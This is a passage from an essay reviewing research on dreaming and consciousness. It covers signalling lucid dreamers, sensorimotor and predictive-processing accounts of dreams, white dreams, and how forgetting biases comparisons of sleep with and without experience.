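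Three of the teams gave participants simple sums. The American and Dutch teams spoke them aloud, and the German team sent them in Morse code with tones or coloured lights. Participants answered with eye movements, usually one left-right movement for each unit of the answer. The French team worked with a 20-year-old man who has narcolepsy, a disorder in which people are very sleepy by day and enter REM sleep quickly. The team asked him to count taps on his hand, to tell tones, lights or spoken words apart, and to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether he liked chocolate. He answered by twitching his facial muscles.

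The main results include only questions asked in sessions in which the dreamer had signalled lucidity, and during sleep that at least two of three independent experts scored as REM. Four raters, three of whom did not know the right answer, then judged each response. If too few agreed on what the dreamer had signalled, the response counted as unclear.

| Laboratory | People tested | Questions asked | Correct | Wrong | Unclear | No response |
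|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern University, US | 22 | 31 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 19 |
| Osnabrück University, Germany | 10 | 54 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 49 |
| Sorbonne University, France | 1 | 65 | 21 | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| Donders Institute, Netherlands | 3 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| All | 36 | 158 | 29 (18.4%) | 5 (3.2%) | 28 (17.7%) | 96 (60.8%) |

The French patient gave 21 of the 29 correct answers, so the overall success rate is a poor guide to what most lucid dreamers can do. The other three teams asked 93 questions and got eight correct answers and three wrong ones. Each sum they asked had at least four possible answers. If all eleven clear answers had been guesses with a one-in-four chance of success, eight or more would have been right only about once in 800 experiments. Luck therefore does not explain these conversations, although they are rare and unreliable.

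All three experts scored REM sleep for 26 of the 29 correct answers, which suggests that the participants were asleep when they gave them. The clearest American example is more debatable. A 19-year-old who had reported only two previous lucid dreams signalled that he was lucid, then twice gave the right answer to "8 minus 6", the first time within three seconds. He later described being inside a video game, losing control of his muscles and hearing the blood rush to his ears. Konkoly and colleagues accept that this could have been sleep paralysis, in which a person becomes aware while the muscles are still slack. But they argue that his EEG showed very little of the alpha activity that often accompanies arousal, and that he would probably have answered the next two sums, which he failed to do, if he had been close to waking. Other participants heard the questions as part of their dreams.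 The French patient dreamed of being at a party and heard the experimenter's voice like a film narrator's, and a Dutch participant heard the sums from something like a car radio.

Later studies extended the method. In 2023, Başak Türker and colleagues questioned lucid dreamers with narcolepsy, who answered with facial twitches. *Using Real-time Reporting to Investigate Visual Experiences in Dreams*, published by Konkoly, Al-Youssef and colleagues in early 2026, describes a study in which nine healthy lucid dreamers and four with narcolepsy used a small vocabulary of signals to report what they saw. They opened and closed their eyes within the dream, and used different patterns of sniffs, eye movements or facial twitches to report whether the dream eyes were open and whether they could see anything. Eleven of the participants produced 150 signals in REM sleep, but 102 of these came from two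 people.

Participants reported seeing something in 21 of 24 cases when their dream eyes were open, and in 13 of 25 when they were closed. One said afterwards that the landscape outside a car had disappeared when they closed their eyes, and another that everything stayed as clear as before. These results seem to count against the objection that sleepers carry out a memorised task unconsciously. Sleepers who merely acted out what happens in waking life would have signalled "nothing visible" whenever their dream eyes closed. The dreamers seem instead to have reported whether they saw anything, which they could not have known in advance.

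Greenwood (2026), in *The New Science of Dreaming*, describes another experiment Karen Konkoly was running at the University of Cambridge in August 2026. About 50 people were to practise, as they fell asleep, twitching a cheek to show which side a light, sound or vibration came from. The researchers hoped that some would keep responding while asleep.

If a sleeper understands a new question, works out the answer and signals it, the sleeper has cognitive access to the question. This access does not prove that the sleeper has any experience, but advocates of all five main theories accept such answers as evidence of experience when the person is awake. They have no good reason to reject the same kind of evidence because the person is in REM sleep.

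### Are lucid dreams the only dreams that people experience?

A sceptic can accept all this and still claim that only lucid dreams are experiences. Lucid dreams are unusual, many participants in these experiments had trained to have them, and Windt cites a study that described lucid dreaming as a hybrid state between dreaming and wakefulness. On this view, becoming lucid is a kind of partial awakening, and the dreamer experiences nothing before then.

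Lucid dreamers do not usually remember their experience as starting when they became lucid. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a dreamer who was crawling along a pavement in San Francisco, wondered why walking was impossible, noticed a man walking upright, grew afraid, and only then reasoned that this must be a dream. The puzzlement and fear came before lucidity and led to it. Someone who holds that only lucid dreams are experiences would have to say that the dreamer did not experience the crawling or the fear, but acquired false memories of them on becoming lucid. That is possible, but it adds a second version of the cassette theory, in which the false memories arrive during sleep rather than on waking, and nothing in the evidence requires it.

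In two cases, people also signalled from dreams without knowing they were dreaming. One of LaBerge's participants made five sets of eye movements during and after a lucid dream. The second set was the agreed signal for having woken up, but he was still asleep and had only dreamt of waking. He then realised his mistake and signalled that he was lucid again. He thought he was awake when he gave the mistaken signal, so he was not lucid at that moment, but he still made a deliberate report about his own state.

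The other case comes from the German team in the 2021 study. A sleeper answered "5 minus 2" correctly during REM sleep without first signalling lucidity. On waking, this person described a dream of lying in bed in the sleep laboratory, noticing a beeping lamp and concentrating on the sum, and said, "I am not aware that I am dreaming." This was the only correct answer to 379 questions that the American and German teams put to people in non-lucid REM sleep. It could be a coincidence, although the dream report fits it well. The 366 questions that got no response do not show that non-lucid dreamers experience nothing, because a dreamer who takes the dream for reality may not realise that a flickering light is a question.

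Neither case would settle the matter alone, and LaBerge's participant had been lucid shortly before. But lucidity often arrives gradually, and some patients act out dreams they take to be real. Together with the two cases, this evidence makes the fallback hard to defend. Becoming lucid appears to change only what the dreamer knows and how critically they think. Someone who holds that experience itself requires that kind of self-knowledge would disagree, but would need independent evidence for the requirement.

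### What remains of the sceptical view

A determined sceptic can still attribute all these results to unconscious processes. Windt argues that this is a defect of Dennett's challenge, because once a sceptic refuses to treat reports as evidence, no recording can decide between experience and unconscious composition, and the question is no longer the empirical one Dennett took it to be. Windt defends dream reports by inference to the best explanation. If people have experiences during sleep, that readily explains why they wake up with memories of them and why their reports fit what their eyes, lungs and limbs were doing. The cassette theory can account for the same facts only by giving the unconscious process more and more of the abilities that people ordinarily take as signs of awareness.

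Dennett's doubts also apply to waking experience. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), he argued that over very short periods there may be no difference between changing an experience before it becomes conscious and changing the memory of it immediately afterwards. If this argument undermines dream reports, it also undermines reports of waking perception, including those in the experiments psychologists use to test theories of consciousness, so it cannot justify excluding only dreams as evidence.

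Doubts about the accuracy of dream reports are much better founded. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel found that from about 1930 to 1960 people generally believed that dreams had little colour, and that this opinion reversed in the 1960s. Dreams themselves probably did not change so much. But Windt points out that the only study of individual reports from the 1940s found about as much colour in them as in later ones. People were wrong about their dreams in general, but this does not show that they were wrong about a dream they had just woken from. This is a good reason to wake people and ask about one particular dream, as sleep laboratories do.

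Even then, dreamers' reports can be mistaken. A German participant in the 2021 study correctly answered "4 minus 0" but remembered the question as "4 plus 0", and some other participants could not recall the exchange with the experimenter at all. Such mistakes are compatible with having had an experience, but they count against treating a report as a full record of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Melanie Rosen has used the fragility of dream memory to argue for a more limited scepticism of this kind.

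The evidence that dreams are experiences during sleep is also stronger for REM sleep than for NREM sleep. LaBerge's signals, the answers in the dialogue studies and the acted-out dreams all come from REM sleep. For NREM dreams, researchers still depend mainly on what people say after waking. It is reasonable to believe these reports too, because it would be odd if equally detailed memories came from experiences in REM sleep but from unconscious composition in NREM sleep. However, the most carefully controlled comparisons of sleep with and without dreams use only awakenings from NREM sleep, so they rely on this less direct evidence.

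## Experience without sensory input or movement

In all five theories described so far, the source of experience is inside the brain. Other theorists think this leaves out something essential, because people see by moving their eyes, turning their heads and walking around things. Dreams are hard to explain on this view, because a dreamer can seem to walk through a city while lying in bed with closed eyes and slack muscles.

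### The sensorimotor theory

The psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë proposed the best-known theory of this kind. In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001), they propose that seeing is a way of exploring the surroundings. It depends on a practical grasp of the regular ways sensory input changes with movement, which they call sensorimotor contingencies. They reject the idea that seeing consists in activating a picture of the world in the brain. Even if scientists found that a certain rhythm in the cortex always accompanied seeing, they would still have to explain why that rhythm produces experience when similar rhythms elsewhere in nature do not.

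According to O'Regan and Noë, seeing differs from hearing because it follows different rules for how movement changes sensory input, and nothing in the nerve signals themselves is visual or auditory. When the eyes turn, the image shifts and distorts across the retina. The image expands when a person walks forward and goes blank when the eyes close. Sounds do not change when the eyes move or close, but turning the head changes how much earlier a sound reaches one ear than the other.

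In *Skill, corporality and alerting capacity in an account of sensory consciousness* (2005), O'Regan, Myin and Noë argue that feeling a sponge's softness is knowing, in a practical way, that it yields when pressed. They also argue that perceptions have a sensory feel, and thoughts do not, because of two properties that they think scientists could measure. Corporality is the extent to which activity in a neural channel depends systematically on movements of the body. Alerting capacity is the extent to which changes in that channel automatically attract a person's attention. Seeing a bell has both properties, because moving the head changes the view and any sudden movement of the bell attracts attention, whereas remembering a bell has neither.

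The claim that experience depends on the body has stronger and weaker versions, and dreams are a problem mainly for the strongest. On that version, experience partly consists in current interaction with the surroundings, so a brain without that interaction could not have the experience, whatever its neurons were doing. On a weaker version, experience draws on skills acquired through past interaction, which the brain can use while the body is at rest. An even weaker version, which almost every theorist accepts, is that signals from the body influence what people experience.

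### The objection from dreaming

Revonsuo (2002), in *Dreaming and the place of consciousness in nature*, calls dreaming a serious anomaly for O'Regan and Noë's theory. The objection can be set out in four steps:

1. In REM sleep, people often have visual experiences of being in a world, much like those of waking life.
2. During these experiences they do not interact with the things they see, because those things are not there.
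3. If visual experience partly consisted in current interaction with the things a person sees, nobody could have it without that interaction.
4. Therefore, visual experience does not consist, even partly, in such interaction.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Experiments in which lucid dreamers signal what they see support the claim that dreams include visual experience. Defenders of the strong version have to argue that dreams are a different kind of experience from perception, or that sleepers do interact with the world.

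According to the blog post *Must be dreamin'* (2015), O'Regan and Noë reply that dreams may seem like pictures in the head without the brain containing any pictures. They add that dreams are disorganised because no outside stimulus holds the scene steady. Some dreams fit this description. In the 2026 study in which lucid dreamers signalled whether they could see, Konkoly and colleagues quote a participant whose surroundings changed whenever they closed and reopened their dream eyes. Computers appeared in a blue room, and a place full of zombies became a cooking class. But another participant did the same thing about five times and generally found the same view. Bucci and Grasso, in *Sleep and Dreaming in the Predictive Processing Framework*, cite an analysis that found bizarre features in only about half of dream reports. Even an unstable dream scene is a visual experience, so if the outside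 world is needed only to keep the scene steady, the brain can produce the scene without it.

Another reply is that sleepers are less cut off than they seem. They twitch and move their eyes a lot, and some of what happens to their bodies gets into their dreams. Bucci and Grasso describe a 1998 experiment in which researchers inflated a blood-pressure cuff above sleepers' knees. One participant dreamt of making her way through a crowd in a school gym when a woman's scarf caught on her leg and would not come off. Windt therefore calls dreams "weakly functionally embodied", meaning that the body still affects them to some degree. This is a good reason not to treat the dreaming brain as completely isolated, but it is not enough to defend the strong version, because the pressure of a cuff cannot account for the gym, the crowd or the woman. Eye movements add little to the defence, since turning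 the eyes behind closed lids in a dark room hardly changes what reaches the retina.

Dreams also break some of the rules that O'Regan and Noë regard as characteristic of vision. One of these is that the view goes blank when the eyes close, but Konkoly's participants often kept seeing after they closed their dream eyes. The numbers are small, but this was much more common in participants with narcolepsy (11 of 17 closures) than in healthy participants (2 of 8). Konkoly and colleagues suggest that expectations may explain the difference, because people with narcolepsy often begin to see dreamlike images soon after closing their eyes while awake. If that is right, people's past experience of closing their eyes affects what they see in dreams, as we would expect from the weaker version of the theory.

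Some sensorimotor theorists have replied that experience requires only being poised to move, not actually moving. In a published debate with O'Regan, Block objects that dreamers do not clearly seem poised to move as perceivers are. A defender could answer that dreamers are poised to move their dream bodies, and that the dream scene changes in familiar ways when they do. But the sleeping brain produces both the dream body and the scene, so a defender who says this gives up the claim that experience needs interaction with the world. Corporality raises the same difficulty. If only real movements count towards it, dreams have little corporality and should feel like thoughts, which they often do not. If dreamed movements also count, a brain can have corporality on its own.

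The most plausible reply is that past interaction is enough. A brain that has spent years learning how things look as the body moves could go on using that knowledge in sleep. Ordinary dreams cannot refute this, because everyone who reports a dream has such a past. People born without limbs are a more informative case. *Rapid Eye Movements in Sleep Furnish a Unique Probe Into Consciousness* cites evidence that at least 20% of these people have phantom limbs, which suggests that the brain's model of the body is partly inborn. The evidence is not decisive, though, because they have moved the rest of their bodies and seen other people's limbs. The reply also makes the theory much less distinctive, because defenders of workspace theory or recurrent processing theory could readily agree that brains learn to see by interacting with the world.

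### Waking and dreaming as models of the world

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger shares Revonsuo's view that waking experience, like dreaming, is a simulation, but one that the senses constrain. They argue that if the brain can produce the experience of a whole world during sleep, it probably does the same when we are awake. Metzinger calls waking experience an "online simulation", and he and Windt have described waking life as "a form of online dreaming" (quoted by Hobson and colleagues).

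Metzinger's favourite example is colour. Objects reflect light of different wavelengths, but he holds that the colours people see belong to the brain's model, not to the objects. The experience of having a body seems to be partly a construction too. In the rubber-hand illusion, an experimenter strokes a visible rubber hand and the participant's own hidden hand at the same time. The participant feels the touch on the rubber hand, and may flinch when someone appears to injure it. Metzinger compares waking experience to a flight simulator whose user does not realise it is one. He means that people experience the world through a model, not that the world is unreal.

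Dreams are strong evidence that a brain can produce an experience of a world without perceiving one at the time. They do not by themselves show that waking perception is the same thing with sensory input added. Someone who believes that perception involves direct contact with objects can accept that dreams often feel the same and still hold that they are a different kind of state. The world-model view is simpler because it explains both states in the same way, as well as why people mistake dreams for waking life. But it does not explain which models come with experience. For example, the brain can presumably model the body's balance without the person experiencing anything.

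### How predictive processing explains dreams

Predictive processing describes how such a model might work. Hobson and Friston (2012), in *Waking and dreaming consciousness*, begin with the example of a glance. When something the brain has not predicted appears at the edge of a person's view, a prediction error travels up to the visual cortex, which forms the hypothesis that an object is there. The cortex then sends out predictions of what the eyes will see when they point at the object, and of the signals that will come from the eye muscles once the eyes have turned. The muscles' current signals don't match these predictions, so reflexes turn the eyes until they do. The object is now in the centre of view, as predicted, and the visual prediction error disappears.

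In REM sleep, neurons that release noradrenaline, serotonin and histamine largely stop firing. Hobson and Friston propose that this dampens the cells that signal sensory prediction errors. In the formula for combining expectation with input, *w* falls towards zero, so someone who expects a tree to be 10 metres away perceives it at 10 metres, whatever signals arrive from the eyes. Acetylcholine boosts the corresponding cells at higher levels. The brain therefore continues to generate and revise predictions, but the senses no longer correct them. Hobson and Friston give the example of a farmer who dreams of a farm quite unlike the real one and still takes it to be the same farm, because no sensory error corrects the mistake.

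The theory uses the same mechanism to explain why the sleeper stays still. It treats a command to move as a prediction about the state of the muscles, which reflexes normally fulfil by moving the body. When the prediction errors from the muscles are turned down, the predictions no longer move the limbs. The eyes still move, and Hobson and Friston suggest that the brain can safely allow this because it does not disturb the body's posture.

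These eye movements are central to the account because dreaming explains unexpected eye movements as waking perception explains unexpected visual input. During REM sleep, the pons, a part of the brainstem, generates predictions about eye movements without any visual prompt. These predictions make the eyes move and also send the cortex a signal that it has to explain. A good explanation of why the eyes have turned is that there was something to look at, so the cortex comes up with an object, which may then appear in the dream.

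Much of the evidence comes from cats. In REM sleep, large electrical waves occur in the pons, in the lateral geniculate nucleus (which relays signals from the eyes) and in the visual cortex at the back of the brain. Certain cells in the pons fire just before the eyes move. When the eyes turn right, the wave in the right geniculate nucleus is twice as large as in the left, so the visual system receives information about the direction before the eyes move. The cells in the pons are also about six times as excitable in REM sleep as in waking. Hobson and Friston believe similar activity occurs in people, but Konkoly and colleagues note that researchers have not yet reliably detected these waves in humans.

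Bucci and Grasso use predictive processing to explain the character of dreams. Lower levels of the brain's model represent fine, rapidly changing detail, while higher levels represent more abstract and lasting features. If the lower levels are unreliable in sleep, the brain has to rely on the higher ones, which could explain why dreams lack detail and combine things that do not belong together, such as a man and a duck's wings. Without feedback from the senses, the brain also moves quickly from one prediction to another.

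Bucci and Grasso also point out two gaps in Hobson and Friston's theory. The theory is about REM sleep, but people dream in NREM sleep too, when the brain's chemistry is different. It also doesn't explain why the sleeping brain's predictions come with any experience at all. Bucci and Grasso propose filling this second gap with integrated information theory, which would then have to explain when sleepers are conscious.

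### Does the account predict anything its rivals do not?

Hobson and Friston predict that the pons and the cortex have direct connections in both directions. They also predict that the same network produces brain responses to eye movements in waking and REM sleep, but that in REM sleep prediction-error cells are turned down in the early visual areas and turned up in later visual, parietal and frontal areas that help direct the gaze. Finally, if a drug reduces the action of noradrenaline and serotonin in a waking animal, the brain's response when the animal looks at a visual target should resemble the waves of REM sleep more closely.

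The predictions about drugs and about early and later visual areas are specific enough to be proved wrong, but they concern how REM sleep works. If both were confirmed, a defender of workspace theory could still say that only broadcast makes the dream conscious, and a defender of recurrent processing theory could still say that only local feedback does. The paper also lists the strangeness of dreams as a prediction, but this was already well known. Hobson and Friston explain it partly by saying that the brain needs to explore unlikely possibilities as well as rehearse what it has learned, so ordinary dreams would fit the theory just as well as strange ones.

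The account differs more clearly from its main rival in the role it gives eye movements. The rival idea is that dreamers move their eyes to look at things they already see in the dream. *Investigation on Neurobiological Mechanisms of Dreaming in the New Decade* describes recordings from electrodes inside the brains of people with epilepsy. Neurons in the medial temporal lobe fired less before an eye movement in sleep and more just after it, much as they do when a waking person is shown a picture. This pattern closely links eye movements to dream images but does not settle which comes first. A new image could appear because the eyes moved, or the dreamer could look towards something and then see it better.

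The participants' signals in Konkoly's study count against the strongest reading of Hobson and Friston's proposal. Participants signalled that they could see something in 18 of 22 short periods with rapid eye movements and in 16 of 27 without any, a difference that could be due to chance. Dream vision evidently does not need a new eye movement every few seconds, although eye movements might still help to start or change a scene.

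Bucci and Grasso also discuss a 2014 experiment on tickling. When people are awake, another person's tickling feels much stronger than their own. Predictive processing explains this by the brain's ability to predict the effects of its own movements. In lucid dreams, being tickled by another dream character felt almost the same as tickling oneself. The theory offers a neat explanation for this too, since the dreamer's brain controls both characters. But the explanation requires only that the brain predicts the effects of its actions, which is compatible with all the other theories.

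### Are dreams more like perception or imagination?

Sensorimotor theorists could more easily deny that dreams are the same kind of experience as perception if dreaming were only vivid imagining. Martin Dresler and colleagues took an early step towards testing whether it is in 2011. As Konkoly and colleagues recount, two lucid dreamers clenched their fists in a dream and signalled the stages of the task. The dreamed movements were accompanied by activity in sensorimotor cortex, the part of the brain involved in controlling and sensing real hand movements. The study had only two participants, so it is more a demonstration than a measurement. It also does not distinguish perception from imagination, because imagining something activates many of the same brain areas as perceiving it.

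A better test compares eye movements, because people's eyes follow a slowly moving object smoothly but usually advance in small jumps, called saccades, when they only imagine one. For *Smooth tracking of visual targets distinguishes lucid REM sleep dreaming and waking*, LaBerge, Baird and Zimbardo (2018) recruited seven people who had lucid dreams several times a week. They asked them to stretch out an arm in the dream and follow the thumbnail with their eyes as it moved slowly in a circle or along a horizontal line, marking the start and end with eye signals. The participants also did the task awake, both with their eyes open and with their eyes closed while imagining the thumb. Six of the seven completed the task in lucid dreams, 27 times in all, always in clear REM sleep.

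Dreaming was much closer to perception than to imagination. When participants tracked a circle, the share of time their eyes moved smoothly was higher than in imagination by 25 percentage points in perception and 22 points in dreaming. The three-point gap between perception and dreaming could easily be due to chance. Participants' eyes made about one more jump every two seconds in dreaming than when they were awake with their eyes open. LaBerge and his co-authors do not count this as a reliable difference, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.03 to 0.94 extra jumps per second, so a small difference is quite possible. The line task gave similar results, although only two people supplied waking data for it.

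Two single cases make the result more convincing. During a lucid dream, one participant only imagined following the thumb, and her eyes moved smoothly for about 29 percentage points less of the time than when people tracked a thumb they could see in the dream. REM sleep therefore does not simply make all slow eye movements smooth. Another participant dreamt of practising the task in the laboratory without realising he was dreaming. His eyes moved smoothly 91% of the time and made no jumps, which is typical of tracking in the lucid dreams and outside the range expected for imagination. This suggests that the result does not depend on lucidity, though it is only one trial.

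LaBerge and colleagues suggest that the brain areas that process visual motion are highly active in REM sleep and have no competing input from the eyes, so dreamed motion can become strong enough to guide eye movements. Another possible explanation is that the commands for moving the dream arm helped guide the eyes, since the target was always the dreamer's own thumb. A target that moved independently, such as a dreamed bird, would help rule this out. The study still makes it hard to dismiss dream vision as ordinary imagination. It also shows that a link between seeing and moving survives in sleep, as a sensorimotor theorist might hope, although there is no real thumb to look at.

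In their 2026 study, Konkoly and colleagues, from Ken Paller's laboratory at Northwestern University and a group in Paris, looked for a similar likeness in the EEG. When people close their eyes while awake, alpha power usually rises over the back of the head. The researchers measured it for five seconds, starting one second after a dreamer signalled opening or closing the dream eyes. Eight people gave 38 signals of each kind. Alpha power rose strongly when the participants closed their eyes while awake, but not when they did so in a dream.

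This result does not show that dreaming is unlike perception. When waking people close their eyes, alpha power rises even in complete darkness, where the view stays the same, so losing an image cannot be the only cause. The sleepers' real eyelids were closed all along. The participants with narcolepsy also did not show the usual rise even when awake.

Three participants signalled at some times that they could see something and at other times that they could not. Their alpha power was lower when they could see. Other studies have found low alpha power in perception and hallucination but higher alpha power in demanding visual imagination, so Konkoly and colleagues think dreaming may resemble perception in this respect too. The evidence is weak, because one of the three signalled an absence of vision only once. The difference was also just as clear at the front of the head as at the back, so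 it may not come from the visual areas. When the participants were awake, imagining a scene did not change their alpha power compared with relaxing, so the eye-tracking study is better evidence that dreaming differs from imagination.

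## What counts as sleep without experience

People who report nothing when researchers wake them may do so for four reasons. They may have had no experience. They may have had a dream and forgotten it before they could describe it. They may have had an experience so slight, such as a bare sense of time passing, that they would not call it a dream. Or they may remember an experience well and not mention it because of how the interviewer asked. For example, someone who was thinking about tomorrow's meeting could truthfully answer no to "Were you dreaming?"

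Only sleepers who had no experience can serve as the baseline for a comparison with dreaming, and sleepers who report no experience may still have had one. *The route to recall a dream* (Nemeth, 2022) divides recall into steps, and forgetting is a failure to store or retrieve the experience. If the dream left no trace, no interview can recover it. Sleepers may also report nothing because the experience was too slight or the question was poor. In those cases all the steps may have succeeded, and a better interview could reveal the experience.

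Sleepers can also keep a memory that they cannot recall when awake. Evans, Gustafson and colleagues (1966), in *Response during Sleep with Intervening Waking Amnesia*, gave people suggestions during stage 1 sleep. The participants could not recall the suggestions when awake, but they responded to them again when asleep on a later night, sometimes months afterwards. It is therefore risky to treat a lack of recall as evidence that nothing happened during sleep, although responding to a suggestion does not prove that the sleeper experienced it.

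*Evoked Alpha Power is Reduced in Disconnected Consciousness During Sleep and Anesthesia* (2018) puts unconsciousness at 58% of awakenings from N2 and 77% of awakenings from N3. These figures appear to be the shares of awakenings without recalled content in the 2013 study by Siclari and colleagues. If so, the 2018 paper counts every white dream as unconsciousness.

### White dreams: forgotten or faint?

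Stucky traces one of the earliest recorded white dreams to an experiment published in 1938, in which researchers woke someone from what is now called N2. The reported rate of white dreams in N2 varies widely. It was 8% in the data that Wong and colleagues pooled, 16% in *Structural differences between REM and non-REM dream reports assessed by graph analysis* (2020), and 36% in Michalak, Marzoli and colleagues (2026), *Immersive NREM2 dreaming preserves subjective sleep depth against declining sleep pressure*. The rates probably differ because sleepers draw the line between a white dream and no dream in different places, depending on their instructions, rather than because the sleepers themselves differ that much between laboratories.

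The traditional explanation is that a white dream is an ordinary dream whose content the person has forgotten. Elce, Bergamo and colleagues (2025), in *The individual determinants of morning dream recall*, tested this with 204 healthy adults in Italy. For 15 days the participants wore a motion sensor on the wrist and, on waking at home, recorded the last thing they had experienced. On average they recalled some content on 58% of mornings, had a white dream on 14% and reported no dream on 28%. People were more likely to report a dream, whether white or with content, after long nights with little deep sleep. Older people, and people who did worse on a test of ignoring distracting information, were less likely to recall a dream's content. Scores on tests of verbal and visual memory made no clear difference.

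Elce and colleagues conclude that white dreams are real dreams that people remember less well. Their results are good evidence against the more sceptical idea that the feeling of having dreamt is just a false impression on waking. If it were, nights followed by a report of a white dream should look like nights followed by a report of no dream. The results are weaker evidence about whether the lost dreams were vivid, because faint dreams might also need long, light sleep, and distraction might wipe out a faint memory more easily than a strong one.

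Peter Fazekas, Georgina Nemeth and Morten Overgaard have proposed that white dreams are faint from the start. On this view, the sleeper is dreaming, but the experience is too faint to contain any detail, so even a sleeper with perfect memory would have little to report.

After each white dream, Michalak and colleagues asked participants whether they had the impression of having forgotten a rich and detailed experience. About 70% of the time, they did not. That fits the idea that white dreams are faint, although someone who has forgotten a dream may also have forgotten how rich it was. Michalak and colleagues suggest that white dreams often occur because the brain fails to store experiences that were not very striking. This is probably the best explanation of most cases, since it accounts for both the effect of distraction and the missing impression of richness. The remaining 30% may well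 be vivid dreams that people forgot. Either way, the person had an experience, so white dreams do not belong in the baseline.

### Experiences that people may not call dreams

In *Does Consciousness Disappear in Dreamless Sleep?* (2016), Windt, Nielsen and Thompson criticise what they call the "default view", that people are conscious during sleep only when they dream. They use "dream" narrowly, to mean the hallucination of being present in a world, here and now. Sleep without such dreams can still contain experience, and they describe three kinds.

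The best-supported kind is thoughts and isolated images with no surrounding scene. These are common as people fall asleep and in NREM sleep. In the 2020 study of dream reports, 43% of the 87 reports from N2 described isolated images and another 14% described something conceptual rather than visual, so more than half would probably not count as dreams in the narrow sense.

Sleepers may also have sensations and perceptions that come mainly from the body or the surroundings. Windt and colleagues cite evidence that most sleepwalkers report dreaming of the place where they are actually sleeping. They also mention people who have driven while sleepwalking, which suggests that they perceived the road. By contrast, a patient who stood up in bed during N3, raised an arm and later reported trying to hold up a collapsing roof was probably having an immersive dream. The sleepwalkers' reports are better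 evidence of conscious perception than the driving, because someone might steer a car using unconscious perception.

The most disputed kind of sleep experience has no images, thoughts or sense of self. Many classical Indian philosophers held that a bare awareness continues in deep sleep, and some experienced meditators say they "witness" their sleep in this way. Studies have found that these meditators have unusual EEG activity in NREM sleep, including more fast activity. But years of meditation could change the sleeping brain without producing this experience, and people who learn from their tradition that the state exists may be readier to report it. Windt and colleagues say only that it would be a distinct kind of experience if researchers could establish it rigorously. They also suggest that some people with insomnia may have something similar. People with insomnia are more likely than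 good sleepers to say they were already awake when researchers wake them from N2 or REM sleep, but ordinary thinking during sleep would explain this just as well.

Windt and colleagues leave open which parts of sleep, if any, are truly unconscious. Their framework matters for testing theories of consciousness because a researcher who asks only about dreams may be comparing immersive dreams with a mixture of thoughts, sensations and unconsciousness. Any difference the researcher finds in the brain might then reflect immersion rather than consciousness itself.

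### A follow-up question after "nothing"

Michalak and colleagues tried to separate slight experiences from unconsciousness. They recorded 44 healthy adults over several nights and woke them 1,024 times, always from N2. Participants recalled some content 432 times, had a white dream 364 times and reported no experience 228 times. When participants reported no experience, the team asked whether they had felt a sense of presence just before waking, meaning a feeling of being alive, or of the present moment or time passing. On average, participants said yes about half the time.

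Everyone also rated how deeply they had been sleeping, on a scale from 1 to 5. People who reported no experience rated their sleep as shallower than people who had dreamt, and the answers to the follow-up question explained why. Sleep felt shallowest after a bare sense of presence, and over half a point deeper after a recalled dream, a white dream or complete unconsciousness. If the researchers had treated all the "nothing" reports as one group, they would have concluded that unconscious sleep feels light. Sleep also felt deeper after richer, more immersive dreams and shallower after more thought-like ones.

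The ratings also show that felt depth is a poor guide to whether someone was conscious. Sleep felt deeper as the night went on, even though slow-wave activity declined, and dreams became more immersive over the same hours. Michalak and colleagues think immersive dreams may help keep sleep feeling deep, but they acknowledge that their correlational study cannot establish this. Unlike felt depth, sleepiness after waking was highest after unconsciousness and lower after any kind of experience, including a sense of presence.

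This difference in sleepiness suggests that people were not simply guessing when they answered the follow-up question, but it does not show that they were right about having been conscious. A person who wakes up feeling that their sleep was light might infer that they must have been conscious. The link between people's answers and how deep their sleep felt would then come partly from the way they answer. The feeling might also have begun with the alarm, which lasted a second and a half. Individuals varied widely in how often they said yes, which could mean that they slept differently or understood an unusual question differently. It is too early to conclude that people had an experience in half of all cases where they report "nothing", but researchers cannot rule this out without asking the follow-up question.

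### The method of waking and the choice of sleepers

In Stucky's review of 69 studies, people woken by name recalled content more often than people woken by an alarm, but only in NREM sleep, where the difference was roughly 20 percentage points. Participants recalled content 7 points more often in studies that described their awakenings as gentle than in other studies. They recalled it about 9 points less often in studies that ran over several days than in single-day studies, perhaps because they grew tired of being woken. Like the effect of the alarm, these differences probably reflect forgetting, although days of broken sleep could also change how much people dream.

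Some of the variation comes from differences between sleepers. Stucky used the database that Wong and colleagues assembled to calculate how often each person recalled a dream, then shuffled the reports 10,000 times among people of the same sex and age group in the same study. If individuals did not differ, their recall rates should have varied about as much in the real data as in the shuffled data. In NREM sleep, with 151 people, the real rates varied clearly more. Stucky found no such effect in REM sleep, but only 70 people had enough awakenings to be included, so the analysis could have missed a smaller effect.

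People may differ in how often they dream in NREM sleep, how well they remember their dreams, or how readily they recognise a faint experience. A study that pools everyone's awakenings may therefore end up comparing people instead of states, because people who often recall dreams will supply most of the dream reports and those who rarely do will supply most of the "nothing" reports. Researchers can avoid this by comparing each person's awakenings only with that person's other awakenings.

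Stucky adds that the usual questions, whether sleepers dreamed and what was going through their minds, may both miss subtle experiences such as a sense of calm. That could be why it made so little difference which question was asked. One study that trained participants in the questionnaire beforehand obtained many dream reports even from N3.

### What forgetting does to a comparison

Suppose that some measure of brain activity averages 20 when a sleeper is having an experience and 10 when they are not. These numbers are invented. The true difference is 10. Now suppose that 40% of the people who report nothing have forgotten a dream, and that brain activity during forgotten dreams is the same as during remembered ones. The average for the "nothing" group is then

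0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = 14

and the researchers measure a difference of 20 − 14 = 6, which is 60% of the true one. In general, if a fraction *f* of the "nothing" reports hide a dream,

measured difference = (1 − *f*) × true difference

The researchers would need nearly three times as many awakenings to detect the smaller difference as reliably, provided the scores vary as much as before. The difference shrinks less if forgotten dreams involve weaker activity than remembered ones.

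Forgetting of this kind cannot explain a difference that a study finds, but it can hide one, so finding no difference is weak evidence that none exists. It also makes theories hard to refute. If researchers found brain-wide ignition before some "nothing" reports, a defender of workspace theory could say that those sleepers had dreamed and forgotten it.

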